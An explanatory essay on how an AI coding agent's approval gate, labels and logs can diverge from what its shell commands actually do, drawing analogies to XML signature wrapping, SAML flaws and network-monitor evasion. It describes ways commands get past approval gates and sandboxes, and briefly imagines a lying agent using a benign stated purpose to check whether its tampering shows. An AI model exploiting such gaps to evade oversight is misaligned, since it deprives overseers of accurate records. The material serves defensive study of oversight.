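# The gap between an AI agent's logged action and its real effect

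## How an agent's action is described, approved, run and recorded

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on a computer, such as by opening and changing files, starting programs or sending messages. The model only produces text. A second program reads that text, finds the requested action and carries it out. Along the way, most systems describe the action to a person, classify it as, for example, "read" or "write", decide whether to permit it, and log it. People who oversee an agent rely largely on these descriptions, because an agent takes far more actions than a person could follow on the machine itself.

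An action's description can be wrong. A log can list a command as a "read" when it wrote a file, and the person who approved the command may have done so because of that word. The gap between an agent's logged action and its real effect is the difference between how the action is described and what running it changed or started. People working in computer security encountered the same problem in signed documents and network traffic well before language models could run commands, and much of what we know about it comes from their work.

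### From a reply to an effect

The harness is the program around the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines it as everything a multi-step agent needs between a person and the company serving the model: the code that sends requests and reads replies, the tools, the permission rules, the stored conversation, and the display. Joshi describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". A tool call is the model's request that the harness run a particular tool with particular arguments.

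The companies that sell the models describe the arrangement in the same way. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Its reply contains a block with the name of a tool and a set of named arguments; the customer's application takes out the arguments, runs the operation, and sends the result back in the next request. The cycle repeats until a reply arrives that asks for no tool. OpenAI sets out a five-step version in which the third step, executing code, again falls to the application. (For a few tools, web search among them, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the application usually learns of the call when it is already over.)

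One example is the command "git status". Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, and this command lists the files that differ from the last saved version. Programmers run it throughout the day and generally don't think of it as changing anything.

When an agent wants this list, the model's reply contains a call to a shell tool. A shell, here usually Bash, is a program that reads a line of command text and starts the programs named in it. The call contains the text "git status" and often a short description, such as "Check which files have changed". The model writes both, and no mechanism ensures that they match. Joshi points out that if an approval request shows only the model's description, "a dangerous command can carry a calm reason", and recommends that the harness show its own reason for asking above the agent's words.

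Before an action runs, a component called the gate decides whether to allow it, refuse it, or escalate it by holding it back and referring it to a person. Anthropic documents the gate in its coding agent, Claude Code, at length. When this gate escalates a command, the person sees the model's description, the command text, and a notice from the harness that the command requires approval. The user's rules determine which commands are escalated. Claude Code checks first for a rule that denies the command, then for one that requires asking for approval, then for one that allows it. Instructions in the prompt do not change what the rules permit.

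Claude Code normally runs "git status" without asking the person. It has a built-in set of commands that it recognises as read-only and runs without approval, including the read-only forms of git. If the harness cannot fully parse a command, it asks. The class that a gate, tool or log assigns to an action is its label. Here, the label "read" is the reason nobody looks at the command before it runs.

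The harness now passes the text to the shell. The GNU Project's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, describes what happens next in seven steps. Bash reads the text, splits it into words and operators, and groups these into commands. It then performs expansions, which replace parts of the text with other text such as lists of file names, and sets up redirections, which send a program's output to a file or take its input from one. Finally, it executes the command and usually waits for it to end and collects its exit status, a number that reports success or failure. For "git status", the middle steps involve almost no work because the text is only two words forming one command. Bash still performs every step from scratch on the text alone, without the gate's label or the structure the gate had already worked out.

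Bash then starts git through the operating system, and git opens the project's files the same way. The action has an effect only at this stage, where "effect" means what running the action changes or starts, such as files written, programs launched or messages sent.

The last stage is the record, the stored account of an action that an overseer later reads. Anthropic lists what Claude Code can export to an organisation's monitoring system. One event records the decision on a tool call, and another records the result. With detailed logging on, the two events together include the tool's name, the command text, the model's description, the source of the decision, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. Apart from details of a git commit, none of the listed fields covers files that a shell command changed or programs that it started. The fields contain information the harness already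 has, whereas listing those files and programs would require observation at the operating-system level.

So a single "git status" leaves several accounts behind it, besides the effect that they are all supposed to be about.

| | For "git status" | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "Check which files have changed" | The model, in free text |
| Text requested | git status | The model, as an argument of the tool call |
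| Label | read | The gate, working from the requested text |
| Text handed to the shell | git status | The harness, normally by copying the request |
| Effect | Whatever git wrote or started while it ran | Git and the operating system, given the files and settings they found |
| Log line | read; git status; succeeded | The harness, from the request, the label and the exit status |

The two rows that have identical text here can differ in other cases. Anthropic notes that a permission decision may rewrite a tool's input, so the event for the decision and the event for the result can carry different values. This is intended behaviour, and a log that kept only the original request would not include the rewritten input.

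### What would make the log line "read" true

If an overseer opens the log a week later and finds "read" beside "git status", the label could mean at least two things. It could mean that the gate classified the command as a read, which would be true even if the command had gone on to erase the disk. Or it could mean that the command only read when it ran on that occasion and on that machine. An overseer searching for damage surely takes it in the second sense, in which the label describes an event that the harness may not have observed.

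The exit status does not help much, because it reports whether git thinks its own job went well. A program that writes a file as part of its job reports success after writing it. Nor does the timing of the entry inspire confidence. Joshi recommends that a harness write any call with side effects to its log before the tool starts, and the reason is a good one: after a crash, the harness can then tell the model that the outcome is unknown and needs checking. But a line with that origin describes something that has not happened yet. (The rule also applies only to calls with side effects, so the harness has to have labelled the call correctly in order to follow it.)

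Someone could support the stronger claim by watching the run and listing every write and every program launched, or by showing beforehand that this text, run under these conditions, can't have any effect that "read" excludes. Neither is quite trivial even for "git status", which by default refreshes git's own index file and writes it back to disk.

### Commands, states and effects

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of how coding agents approve shell commands, provides a notation for this problem. A command text s runs in a state σ, which is everything outside the text that the command's effect depends on. Li models the state as the workspace (the project folder where the agent works), the rest of the file system, and the environment variables (named settings that a program inherits when it starts). Eff(s, σ) stands for the effects when Bash executes s in σ with no restrictions around it. The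 effects Li counts are the programs that start, each with its arguments, and lasting changes to files. A policy divides effects into permitted and prohibited ones.

A gate has a parser, the part of a program that turns a string into a structure it can act on, and a set of rules that it applies to the structure. Its decision δ on the command s is therefore

δ(s) = rules(parse(s))

and takes one of the values allow, ask or deny. If the value is allow, the gate sends the original string s to a shell, and the shell parses it a second time. The gate may also select the confinement κ(s), the limits within which the command runs. A violation occurs when δ(s) is allow and Eff(s, σ) contains at least one prohibited effect. Letting such an action through is an over-allow.

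In this notation, the effect depends on both s and σ, but the decision depends only on s. Suppose a command is harmless in one project folder but has a prohibited effect in another because the folders contain different files. The gate makes the same decision in both. If it allows the command, it permits a violation in the second folder. If it asks or denies, it interrupts harmless work in the first. A better parser would not solve this, because parse(s) cannot contain facts about σ that are not in s. The gate has to check the state too, and real gates do check some of it. Claude Code, for instance, considers the current folder when it judges whether a command stays within the user's working directories.

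The definition of a violation depends on effects that Li observed in real runs, so a strange-looking string that does nothing does not count against a gate. However, Eff covers only what Li's monitors recorded. The tests ran in a container without a network connection, and Li put the reading of confidential files out of scope, so Eff would not include a message sent to a remote server or a secret that the command only read. Remote systems are not part of σ either. In the broader sense of the words, a sent message is an effect and a remote system is part of the state, and an overseer would want to know about both.

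### Where the decision and the effect part

Li distinguishes three places where what happens can differ from what a gate decided, and a single violation may involve more than one of them.

The gate and Bash can parse the same text differently, placing the start or end of a command at different points or splitting it into different words. For example, the gate might find one command with a long argument where Bash finds two commands. Li counts this as a parse divergence only if the difference is what enables the gate to answer "allow". If the gate would have refused the text under either parse, the difference does no harm. A command as simple as "git status" can hardly be parsed in two ways, but agents also write commands with quotation marks, nested commands and several lines, which two parsers are much more likely to read differently.

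A divergence can also arise when the gate and the shell interpret a command the same way. Both identify the same program and arguments, but the program then uses those arguments in a way the gate's rules did not provide for. Li calls this utility divergence, after the small programs, or utilities, that make up most command lines. For example, a rule may permit a program because people use it to inspect files. If that program also accepts the name of an output file as an argument, the rule permits a write as well. It is hard to say which component has failed, because the gate recognised the program correctly, the shell started it correctly, and the program behaved as its manual describes.

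Li's definition of utility divergence covers redirections and environment variables set within the command line. Read literally, it excludes effects that come only from configuration files and so don't appear in the command. But Li lists checks on a project's git configuration among the remedies for utility divergence, so the category is probably meant to be broader than its wording.

The remaining place is the confinement. A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a running program, whatever its command text looked like. A user might ask for a sandbox that blocks all writing, but use a gate whose "allow" also switches the sandbox off for that command. If the command writes a file, the write succeeds despite the user's setting. Li's test for confinement divergence is to run the same command in the same state under the sandbox that the user chose, and see whether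 the prohibited effect disappears. The case deserves its own category because people often count on the sandbox to hold when a gate has misjudged a command, and it cannot do so if the gate's judgement also controls the sandbox.

Some wrong decisions belong to none of these places. A gate may apply its rules in the wrong order, ship with defaults that permit nearly everything, or rely on a classifier that underrates a danger. Li attributes such faults separately.

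In tests of eight shipped coding agents, Li found that every gate allowed some commands whose effects the reference policy prohibited. An inventory of public security advisories about bypassed shell approval lists 171 from July 2025 to October 2026. Li chose many of the test commands to provoke this failure, and advisories cover only what people found and reported, so neither result shows how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. Together, though, they make it hard to attribute the problem to one vendor's mistake.

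### Lying agents, altered logs and ordinary error

An agent that lies about its aims is a different problem. Such an agent could request "git status" to find out whether its earlier tampering shows, and give "Check which files have changed" as its purpose. The command, the label and even a full list of effects would be correct in the log, and only the agent's reason would be misrepresented. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, uses the term *semantic gap* for the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions on the system. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or poisoned text that the agent retrieved may have induced it, and the event on the disk is the same. Even a perfect record of effects would not show which of these had happened.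 Knowing exactly what an agent meant to do is also not enough to establish what its command did.

A log can also be altered after it is written, which is a separate problem. Cryptographic protection can show that a line hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, but not whether the harness was right to record the action as a "read".

The gap can arise without deception, forgery or an attack. Joshi describes cases from a harness that Joshi built and tested. In one, a command with a three-second time limit was reported as timed out but kept running and completed its side effect. In another test, Joshi interrupted a thirty-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion in three runs out of three. Because these observations come from one harness, tested by the person who built it, they are little evidence of how common the fault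 is, but they show that ordinary engineering can cause it. The component that wrote the result and the component that controlled the process were inconsistent about whether the command had stopped. Joshi sorts the failures in the catalogue by cause, and one cause is "two readers", meaning two components that read the same thing differently, such as a checker and a shell, a prompt and a tool list, or a timer and a record.

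## XML signature wrapping, where the part checked is not the part used

Web services faced the problem of two components reading the same message differently about twenty years before coding agents did. *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures* (McIntosh and Austel, 2005) describes how an outsider could rearrange a signed message so that one component verified a genuine signature on one part while another component acted on a different, unsigned part. This attack is called signature wrapping. The cryptography works as designed, but the receiver wrongly treats the valid signature as covering the part it uses.

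### Signing by reference

XML, the Extensible Markup Language, is a text format for structured documents. An XML document is a tree in which one root element contains other elements, and these may contain more. Each element has a name and may have attributes, which are labelled values such as an identifier. McIntosh and Austel note that a program interprets an element by its position in the tree as well as its name, attributes and value. A "Body" element directly inside the root may be the request that a service has to answer, while an element of the same name elsewhere may have no special meaning.

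A digital signature lets a receiver check that data came from the holder of a certain key and has not changed since it was signed. The signer computes a hash of the data, a short value that in practice changes if the data changes at all, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate from an authority the receiver trusts identifies the key's owner.

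In older formats such as OpenPGP, a signature covers the whole document. Gajek, Liao and Schwenk (2007) point out in *Towards a Semantic of XML Signature* that the location of the signed content is therefore implicit, and that removing the content from its place breaks the signature. An XML signature can instead cover part of a document. This is useful when a business message passes through several organisations that may each add something, because the first addition would invalidate a signature over the whole message.

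*XML Signature Syntax and Processing Version 1.1* (Bartel, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard for these signatures. The signer gives an element an identifier, say "theBody", hashes the element, and puts the identifier and the hash into a reference. The signer then hashes and signs the list of references. The receiver checks the signature over that list. For each reference, the receiver also finds the element with the given identifier, hashes it again and compares the two hashes.

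An identifier points to the same element wherever that element is in the document. McIntosh and Austel conclude that the typical signature protects an element's name, attributes and value but not its position, although a program needs all four to interpret the element.

### The stock-quote message

Their example uses SOAP, a format for messages between programs. A SOAP message has an "Envelope" containing an optional "Header", with information about handling the message, and a "Body", with the request. The service in the example charges for stock prices, so it has to verify who is asking and that the request is intact. Its published policy requires customers to sign the Body with a key certified by a trusted authority. A customer asks for the price of IBM shares.

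    Envelope
      Header
        Signature, referring to "theBody"
      Body, identifier "theBody": quote for IBM

An attacker who obtains this message moves the signed Body into a new header element and puts another Body in its original place.

    Envelope
      Header
        Signature, referring to "theBody"
        Wrapper
          Body, identifier "theBody": quote for IBM
      Body, identifier "newBody": quote for MBI

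Gajek and colleagues trace what the verifying component does with the altered message:

1. It reads the reference, which directs it to the element with the identifier "theBody".
2. It searches the document and finds that element inside the Wrapper.
3. It hashes the element. The adversary has preserved it exactly, down to the spaces, so the hash equals the one in the reference.
4. It completes the check of the signature, which the adversary has not touched, and returns "true".

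The component that answers requests reads the Body directly under the Envelope, as SOAP prescribes, instead of searching for an identifier, and finds a request for MBI. The Wrapper causes no error, because a SOAP receiver by default ignores header elements it does not understand. The service therefore accepts the customer's own valid signature as authorization for a request the customer never made. Gajek and colleagues apply the same rearrangement to a more serious case, a payment order in which the signature covers $1,000 and the bank's software pays $2,000.

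McIntosh and Austel consider this version easy to prevent. The altered message satisfies the policy because the policy only required a signed element called Body, anywhere in the message. A better policy would require the signature to cover the Body directly inside the Envelope, which is the one the application will use.

### When the moved element is optional

The better policy works because every SOAP message has a Body. The receiver can therefore require a signature on whatever is in that position. It can't do the same for an optional element, because a valid message may not contain one.

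Suppose the customer adds a "ReplyTo" element to the header, with the address where the service should send its answer. Without this element, the answer goes back over the connection on which the request arrived. The customer signs both the Body and the ReplyTo. To avoid the problem in the previous case, the service requires the Body to be signed and in its proper place. It also requires a signature on any ReplyTo that is in its proper place.

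The adversary moves the ReplyTo, unchanged, into a header element that the service ignores. The signature still verifies because the identifier still leads to the element and the hash matches. The message also satisfies the policy, since the Body is signed and in the right position and there is no unsigned ReplyTo. The service treats the message as having no return address and sends its answer to whoever delivered it.

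In this case everything the service acts on is genuine and signed, and the damage comes from an address it misses. No rule on the receiver's side can fix that alone, because a message from which someone has removed the address looks just like one that never had an address. Only the sender knows whether there was one, so the sender has to record that in the signature. McIntosh and Austel have the sender refer to the element by its full path from the root, written in XPath, instead of by an identifier. If someone then moves the element, the path leads to nothing, the hash does not match, and verification fails. The receiver also has to require a path reference and reject one that uses an identifier.

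A path can be ambiguous when a message contains two elements with the same name at the same level. McIntosh and Austel work through a case where an expiry time is inside a security header that may occur more than once, but their rule works only because of what that particular header means. They do not solve the general problem, or the problem of signed elements whose order matters.

The division of work between sender and receiver is easy to get wrong. Höller, Krumeich and Lo Iacono (2021), in *XML Signature Wrapping Still Considered Harmful*, studied the specification for Germany's electronic health record, in which a patient logs in by signing a random value, the challenge, that the server has just issued. The specification required verifiers to evaluate references by path. But it did not require the patient's software to sign by path, and a verifier can't evaluate a path that the message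 does not contain. A product that followed the specification could therefore have accepted an old login message with a fresh, unsigned challenge in place of the expired, signed one. Höller and colleagues reported their findings to the specification's publisher. They call the findings purely theoretical at that stage, since the products were still in development and other protections might have stopped the attack.

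### Fourteen sign-on systems

The largest body of evidence comes from single sign-on, where a person logs in once with an identity provider and can then use other sites without a new password. Many organisations use the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) for this. The identity provider issues a signed XML statement, called an assertion, that identifies the person and often lists what they may do. The assertion usually reaches the other site through the person's own browser, where they can read and change it.

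*On Breaking SAML* (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) examined 14 SAML frameworks and services over 18 months and found 11 vulnerable to signature wrapping. An attacker needed only one signed assertion, even an expired one. A customer of the identity provider could use his own assertion to log in as somebody else. Encrypting the connection did not help, since the customer receives the assertion legitimately. Two of the other three systems resisted every test. The third resisted wrapping but accepted messages with the signature deleted.

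Several of the systems were vulnerable despite defences that sound sufficient. In three, the identity provider signed the whole message instead of only the assertion. The researchers placed that message, signature intact, inside a new one they had written, so the signature covered only part of what the site received. Another system compared the identifier of the signed element with that of the assertion the site was about to use, and rejected messages in which two elements shared an identifier. A bug in the underlying XML library made it miss some duplicates, so two different elements could pass the comparison.

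One company responded to the researchers' report by accepting only messages with a single assertion. The researchers found no way around this when they tested it by hand, but a few months later they found one with a testing tool they had since built. Restricting a message's structure leaves fewer places where a signed element can go unnoticed, and Höller and colleagues count strict validation of document structure among the measures that help, but it doesn't establish that the signed element is the one being used.

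The simplest failure was in a toolkit that did not check what the identity provider had signed. Any content signed by the provider would pass, including its public metadata.

### A yes or no between two modules

Somorovsky and colleagues trace these failures to an interface that the standards leave unspecified. People tend to think of the receiving site as one block, but it contains a module that verifies signatures and a module that processes the claims in the assertion. Both get the document. The verifying module normally passes on only a Boolean value, a yes or a no. (Gajek and colleagues had described the same arrangement in web services five years earlier: if the answer was "true", the application went on to process the entire document, signed and unsigned parts alike.)

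Suppose D is the document. A "yes" from the verifying module means that D contains some element with a valid signature:

there is an x in D such that valid(x).

The processing module has its own procedure for picking an assertion, so it acts on

y = select(D),

and what it needs is valid(y). The "yes" does not imply that, except where x and y are the same element. The verifying module knew which element x was, but that information did not survive the reduction to a single bit.

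The verifying module also can't easily determine which assertion the processing module will use. Somorovsky and colleagues list several strategies a processing module might follow, such as using the first assertion it finds, using the last, or rejecting any message with more than one. The two modules may even use different XML parsers, as in the 2025 sign-on flaws described in GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*. In all the cases Somorovsky and colleagues describe, the signature verification itself was correct, so testing the verifying module alone would not have revealed the fault.

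### Filtering, marking and locating the signed part

Somorovsky and colleagues define the attack as a game so that they can state what a repair achieves. The adversary holds a document that an identity provider has validly signed, writes a false assertion, combines the two in any way, and submits the result. The adversary wins if, with more than negligible probability, the site uses the false assertion to decide who is logging in and with what rights. The definition is based on what the processing module does, not on the verifying module's result, which would be "valid" either way.

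One countermeasure is to make the verifying module a filter that forwards only the parts of the document that were hashed. The adversary's chance of success is then negligible, because a false assertion can reach the processing module only with a valid signature. The filter protects even a poorly written processing module, which never receives unsigned content.

Strict filtering removes context, so the application can receive disconnected pieces where it expected one document. Gajek and colleagues warn that with some signatures, the filtered data would no longer be XML. For practical use, Somorovsky and colleagues propose a milder filter that keeps the unsigned elements around a signed one but removes their text, so the application still receives a complete tree. They expect it to suit common SAML sign-on, where the application needs none of the removed data, but it would not work with signatures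 that use certain transformations of the document. No XML signature framework implemented it when they wrote.

The other countermeasure keeps the document whole and marks the signed part. The verifying module picks a random value r of l bits, attaches it to the signed element, and passes r along with the document. The processing module uses an assertion only if it carries r. The adversary then has to forge a signature or guess r, so

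Pr(adversary wins) ≤ max(break_sig, 2^−l),

where break_sig is the probability of forging a signature. For a value of 128 bits, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. The bound holds whatever strategy the processing module uses to pick an assertion, but it does depend on that module checking the mark, which the filter does not. There is also a mundane obstacle. The SAML format does not allow extra attributes on an assertion, so a marked document would fail the format check that many systems perform. Somorovsky and colleagues suggest extending the format, or putting the mark into a type of XML node that the check disregards.

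Neither guarantee covers the ReplyTo case. The adversary wins the game only if the site relies on a false assertion, and the stock-quote service overlooked a genuine address without relying on anything false. An older proposal by Gajek and colleagues handles this case better. Their verifying function returns the full path of each signed element instead of "true", and the application compares that path with a list of permitted ones. The path of a ReplyTo inside a Wrapper would not be on the list.

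One of the two systems that resisted every test in effect filtered its input. It copied each assertion into a separate tree, checked that the signature referred to the root of that tree, verified the signature there, and afterwards used only the verified copies. This was fairly easy to build because one program verified the assertions and used them, with the same libraries. Somorovsky and colleagues caution that many organisations can't do this. They may buy a verification library that returns only true or false, or place a security gateway in front of an application whose developers don't know how the gateway finds the signed element.

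### Persistence, and the W3C's advice

*Verification of SAML Tokens* (Mladenov, Mainka and Feldmann, 2014) reports tests of 22 implementations at sites that accept SAML logins. Eleven were still vulnerable to wrapping. The 2012 figure was 11 of 14, but it came from a different sample, so the drop doesn't measure progress. Only one of the 22 accepted a message with its signature deleted, which the researchers had expected because most developers know about that attack. Apparently developers checked for a valid signature much more reliably than they checked what it covered.

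The same tests also found that 17 of the 22 implementations accepted a genuine, correctly signed assertion that an identity provider had issued for a different site. These sites did not read the part of the assertion that named the intended recipient. Comparing the element verified with the element used would not catch this mistake, because both were the same.

Wrapping vulnerabilities still appear. In August 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-18092*, an advisory about a library that read the user's identity from the first matching element anywhere in the document instead of from the signed part. Another 2026 advisory, *CVE-2026-47201*, concerns software that verified a signature but did not check that it belonged to the assertion the software was using.

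This happened despite clear advice from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the XML standards. An early version of the signature standard, Eastlake's *XML-Signature Syntax and Processing* (2001), already had sections headed "Only What is Signed is Secure" and "'See' What is Signed", four years before McIntosh and Austel's paper. In the 2013 version, Bartel and colleagues advise that people and programs that rely on a valid signature should operate on the data the signer signed. So if the verifier converts a document to a standard form before hashing it, the application should use the converted form too. Otherwise an adversary could make changes that the conversion hides from the verifier but not from the application.

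W3C's *XML Signature Best Practices* (2013) includes an example involving approvals. An application expects a document with an "Approval" element and a signature over it. In the altered document, the signature refers to a different Approval element, placed where the format allows any content. An application that checks only whether the signed element is called Approval will accept the document, so W3C tells developers to check the element's position as well as its name. It also recommends signing all parts of a document unless that is impractical. This helps, but the 2012 results show that it isn't a complete defence.

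W3C recommends that verification libraries give applications a way to find out what was signed. The library can return the exact bytes it hashed. This matters most when a signature refers to content on a remote server, because a second fetch may return something different. Programs can't easily compare bytes with what they expected, so W3C also describes returning the signed elements themselves, which the application can match against the ones it is about to use.

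In another example, the signature covers nothing. The signer refers to the Approval by path but misspells a function in the expression. The software raises no error, the path selects no elements, and the signature still verifies. W3C's *XML Signature Best Practices*, in a 2008 editors' draft without official standing, called it "completely meaningless" to verify a signature without knowing what it signs. The published note has milder wording.

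Höller and colleagues suspect that the advice never reached developers in a form they could follow, and they list W3C among the organisations that offer no guidance on wrapping. Including W3C seems a little harsh, given the Approval example. If specialists could overlook that example, a developer who calls a function that returns "true" is unlikely to look for it.

### What a valid check supports

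In all these cases, a check shows that X has some property, for instance that a customer signed it, and a component then acts on Y. The check supports a conclusion about Y only if X and Y are shown to be the same object. Without that, a stronger hash function or a longer key wouldn't have helped, because it would only have strengthened the evidence about an element the service wasn't using.

In the stock-quote message, the signed Body is identical to the original in every character after the move, but it is no longer the request, because only its position made it the request. A comparison therefore has to include whatever gives an element its role. The ReplyTo case shows that this can include whether the element is present at all.

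A gate that checks an agent's commands has a similar interface. It passes on its decision but not the structure it based that decision on, and the shell then parses the text again.

| | Signed sign-on message | Agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| Object checked | The element that the signature refers to | The structure that the gate parsed from the text |
| Answer passed on | Valid or not valid | Allow, ask or deny |
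| Component that acts | The module that processes the claims | The harness and the shell |
| What that component still chooses | Which assertion to use | Which text to hand over, and how to parse it |

An approval of this form means only that the gate found something acceptable. Showing that the shell ran the same thing takes separate evidence, because the harness may have rewritten the arguments or the shell may have parsed them differently. An overseer who reads "allowed" in the record, like the module that received the "yes", can't tell from that alone whether what was checked is what was used.

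The comparison applies to human approval too. Bartel and colleagues advise that a signature meant to convey a person's consent should secure, as exactly as is practical, the information that the person saw. Someone who approves a command after reading only the model's phrase "Check which files have changed" has consented to the phrase, which the shell never receives.

The analogy is imperfect. An agent's command usually carries no signature. The approval is a value inside the harness, with no hash that a later component could check against the text it receives, although a harness can bind an approval to exact arguments. Wrapping also requires an adversary who can alter the document before it reaches the receiver, whereas a harness normally copies the command between its own variables, with no outsider in between. For an ordinary agent, then, substitution of the text is probably a smaller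 worry than two components interpreting the same text differently.

The larger difference is that a command's effect depends on the state in which it runs. Once a site has established which assertion the identity provider signed, it can read the user's name and rights from the assertion itself. Establishing that the shell received exactly the text the gate approved is not enough to determine what the command will do. The XML literature describes a milder version of this problem. McIntosh and Austel could think of no realistic element whose meaning is wholly independent of its position, and W3C warns about fetching remote content twice because the content can change between check and use. But an element's position is part of the document, so a signer can include it by signing a path. A signer can't include the state of a computer this way, because most of that state has no bearing on any given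 command and other programs can change it after the gate approves the command.

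## Parser differentials, where one text has two readings

Two components can receive the same text, on the same computer in the same state, and still act on different things, because each must first turn the text into a structure and the two structures may not match. Security researchers call this mismatch a parser differential.

For two parsers P and Q and a string s, P and Q differ on s when

both accept s, and P(s) ≠ Q(s).

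Ali and Smith (2023), in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, first define a parser differential in nearly the same way, as a valid input from which two parsers build different trees. They then loosen the definition because in some of the cases they collected, the input was invalid, but both parsers accepted it and interpreted it differently. Here, "accept" means that a parser returns a structure, whether or not it should have.

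If P accepts a string and Q rejects it, they don't differ in this sense. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, uses a broader definition that would include this case, since it counts any failure of two components to interpret input equivalently. The distinction matters for a gate, which can ask a person when it fails to parse a command but has no such warning when its parse succeeds and differs from the shell's. *ParseGap* calls such a difference parse divergence when it leads the gate to allow the command.

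### What a differential is not

In a parser differential, two components parse the same text into different trees. Signature wrapping needs only one parser. The attack on the stock-quote message would have worked even if the component that verified the signature and the one that answered the request had shared a single tree, because they searched it in different ways.

A parser differential exists when two programs build different structures from the same text. An ambiguous specification can cause one, because two parsers can both follow it and still handle the open case differently. If they happen to make the same choice, the ambiguity does no harm. A differential can also arise under a clear specification if one of the programs departs from it.

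A bug in one program can cause a differential, as it did in Android. Android used one parser, written in Java, to verify an app's signature and another, written in C++, to unpack the app for installation. Ali and Smith trace the fault to a 16-bit length field that the verifier read as a signed number, which can be negative, so it would read a length of 65,533 as −3. The verifier could therefore look for the app's data in the wrong place and check different bytes from the ones the phone installed. If both parsers had made this mistake, the verifier would have checked the same bytes the phone installed.

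A parser differential can arise without a bug in either program. Ali and Smith point out that it results from the interaction of components that may look free of bugs when examined separately.

### Network monitors and the machines they watch

The problem existed before the term "parser differential". Ali and Smith report that earlier literature usually credits the idea to a study of web certificates, which found that the issuing authority and the browser could read different names from the same certificate. But in the lecture slides *My Favorite Things*, Bratus (2015) applies the term to 1998 work on network monitoring.

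*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examines intrusion detection systems that copy the traffic on a network and search it for patterns typical of attacks. Data crosses a network in packets, which may arrive out of order, so each packet carries a number that gives its position. The receiving machine uses these numbers to reassemble the data. The detection system has to reassemble its own copies in the same way, because a pattern may span several packets. Whether it raises an alarm then depends on the string it has assembled, while the receiving machine acts on a string that it assembled separately.

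Ptacek and Newsham call it insertion when the monitor accepts a packet that the machine discards. For example, the machine assembles "ATTACK" but the monitor assembles "ATXTACK", so the monitor's search for "ATTACK" fails. In evasion, the machine accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so the monitor's string is missing a letter. A stricter monitor would be less vulnerable to insertion but more vulnerable to evasion. In both cases, one program accepts the disputed packet and the other rejects it. But if s is the whole sequence of packets, both programs return a string and the strings differ, which fits the definition above.

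The two programs can also differ over packets that both accept. Suppose one piece of data carries the letters COLD for positions 1 to 4, and a later piece carries RNER for positions 3 to 6. Where they overlap, at positions 3 and 4, a machine that keeps the data it received first assembles COLDER, and one that uses the newer data assembles CORNER. Ptacek and Newsham found that operating systems of the time differed in this, so no fixed rule in the monitor could have been right for all of them. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the old data, while Linux and several others used the new data in some kinds of overlap.

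Some of the faults Ptacek and Newsham found were ordinary mistakes that can be fixed. A monitor that accepts packets with a wrong checksum, for instance, can start verifying checksums. But whether a machine accepts a packet can also depend on its operating system, the packet's route, or whether the machine has run out of memory, and none of this information is in the packet. In the notation used earlier for commands, the machine's interpretation depends on both s and σ, but the monitor has only s. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and every one was vulnerable to each of their attacks.

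### Normalising the traffic first

In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) propose changing the traffic instead of improving the monitor's guesses. They distinguish three problems: incomplete analysis by the monitor, too little information about how the receiving machine behaves, and too little information about the network between the two. More careful programming can fix only the incomplete analysis.

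They first considered other remedies. Detection software running on every machine would have direct access to what that machine assembled, but a site would lose the convenience of watching everything from a few points. Building a database of every machine's behaviour would be a huge task, and the monitor would also need a model of each system in the database.

The monitor could also follow every possible interpretation at once, but the number of interpretations doubles with each ambiguous position. In an example from Handley and colleagues, four positions each have two candidate letters, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible texts, including "root", "nice" and "rice". With 30 positions, the monitor would have to follow more than a billion texts, and an adversary can very easily produce 30 ambiguous packets.

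Their own solution is a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites it before either the monitor or the machine receives it. If N(s) is the rewritten traffic, the aim is that

P(N(s)) = Q(N(s))

for every s, even where P(s) and Q(s) differ. The normaliser has to parse the traffic too, so it is in effect a third parser, and it may choose an interpretation that neither of the others would have chosen. This does no harm to the comparison, because both receive only the result. In the example with four positions, the normaliser keeps the first letter sent for each position, and the monitor and the machine both assemble "noct".

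Handley and colleagues searched the packet formats field by field for ambiguities and arrived at more than 70 normalisations. They recommend applying one even when nobody knows of a corresponding attack, because attackers can't later exploit an ambiguity that the normaliser has removed.

The method has drawbacks. Some packets are legal but still ambiguous. For example, each packet carries a limit on how many network devices may forward it, and a monitor can't determine whether a packet with a low limit will reach its destination. The normaliser can raise the limit, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that sends packets with low limits on purpose. The normaliser also needs memory to hold incomplete data, and an adversary can try to exhaust it. Handley and colleagues confine their analysis to the lower layers of network traffic because no monitor can track the state of every application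 on every machine. Even in those layers, they found an ambiguity in TCP, the protocol that carries most connections, that a normaliser cannot remove.

An agent's gate is better placed than a network monitor because it already sits between the request and the shell and can hold a command back. But shell commands have a much richer syntax than packet headers, so rewriting them into a form that every program parses the same way is more work.

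### The same problem in 2025

The original problem has been known for almost three decades and still exists. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) compared three widely used monitors with current operating systems, testing all nine ways in which two pieces of data can overlap. Each monitor assembled some overlaps differently from the machines it might have to protect.

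Part of the explanation is that two of the monitors use outdated descriptions of how operating systems behave. They let a user select the behaviour of a particular operating system, but the descriptions go back to studies from 2005 and 2007. Windows and Linux have since changed how they treat overlaps in IPv4, the older version of the internet's basic protocol. A copy of another program's parsing rules can become wrong when that program is updated.

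The comparison also shows that parsers can differ even when the specification is clear. The specifications for IPv4 and TCP neither forbid overlaps nor define which data to keep. The specification for IPv6, the newer version of IP, has forbidden overlaps since 2017, but Aubard and colleagues found inconsistencies in all three protocols.

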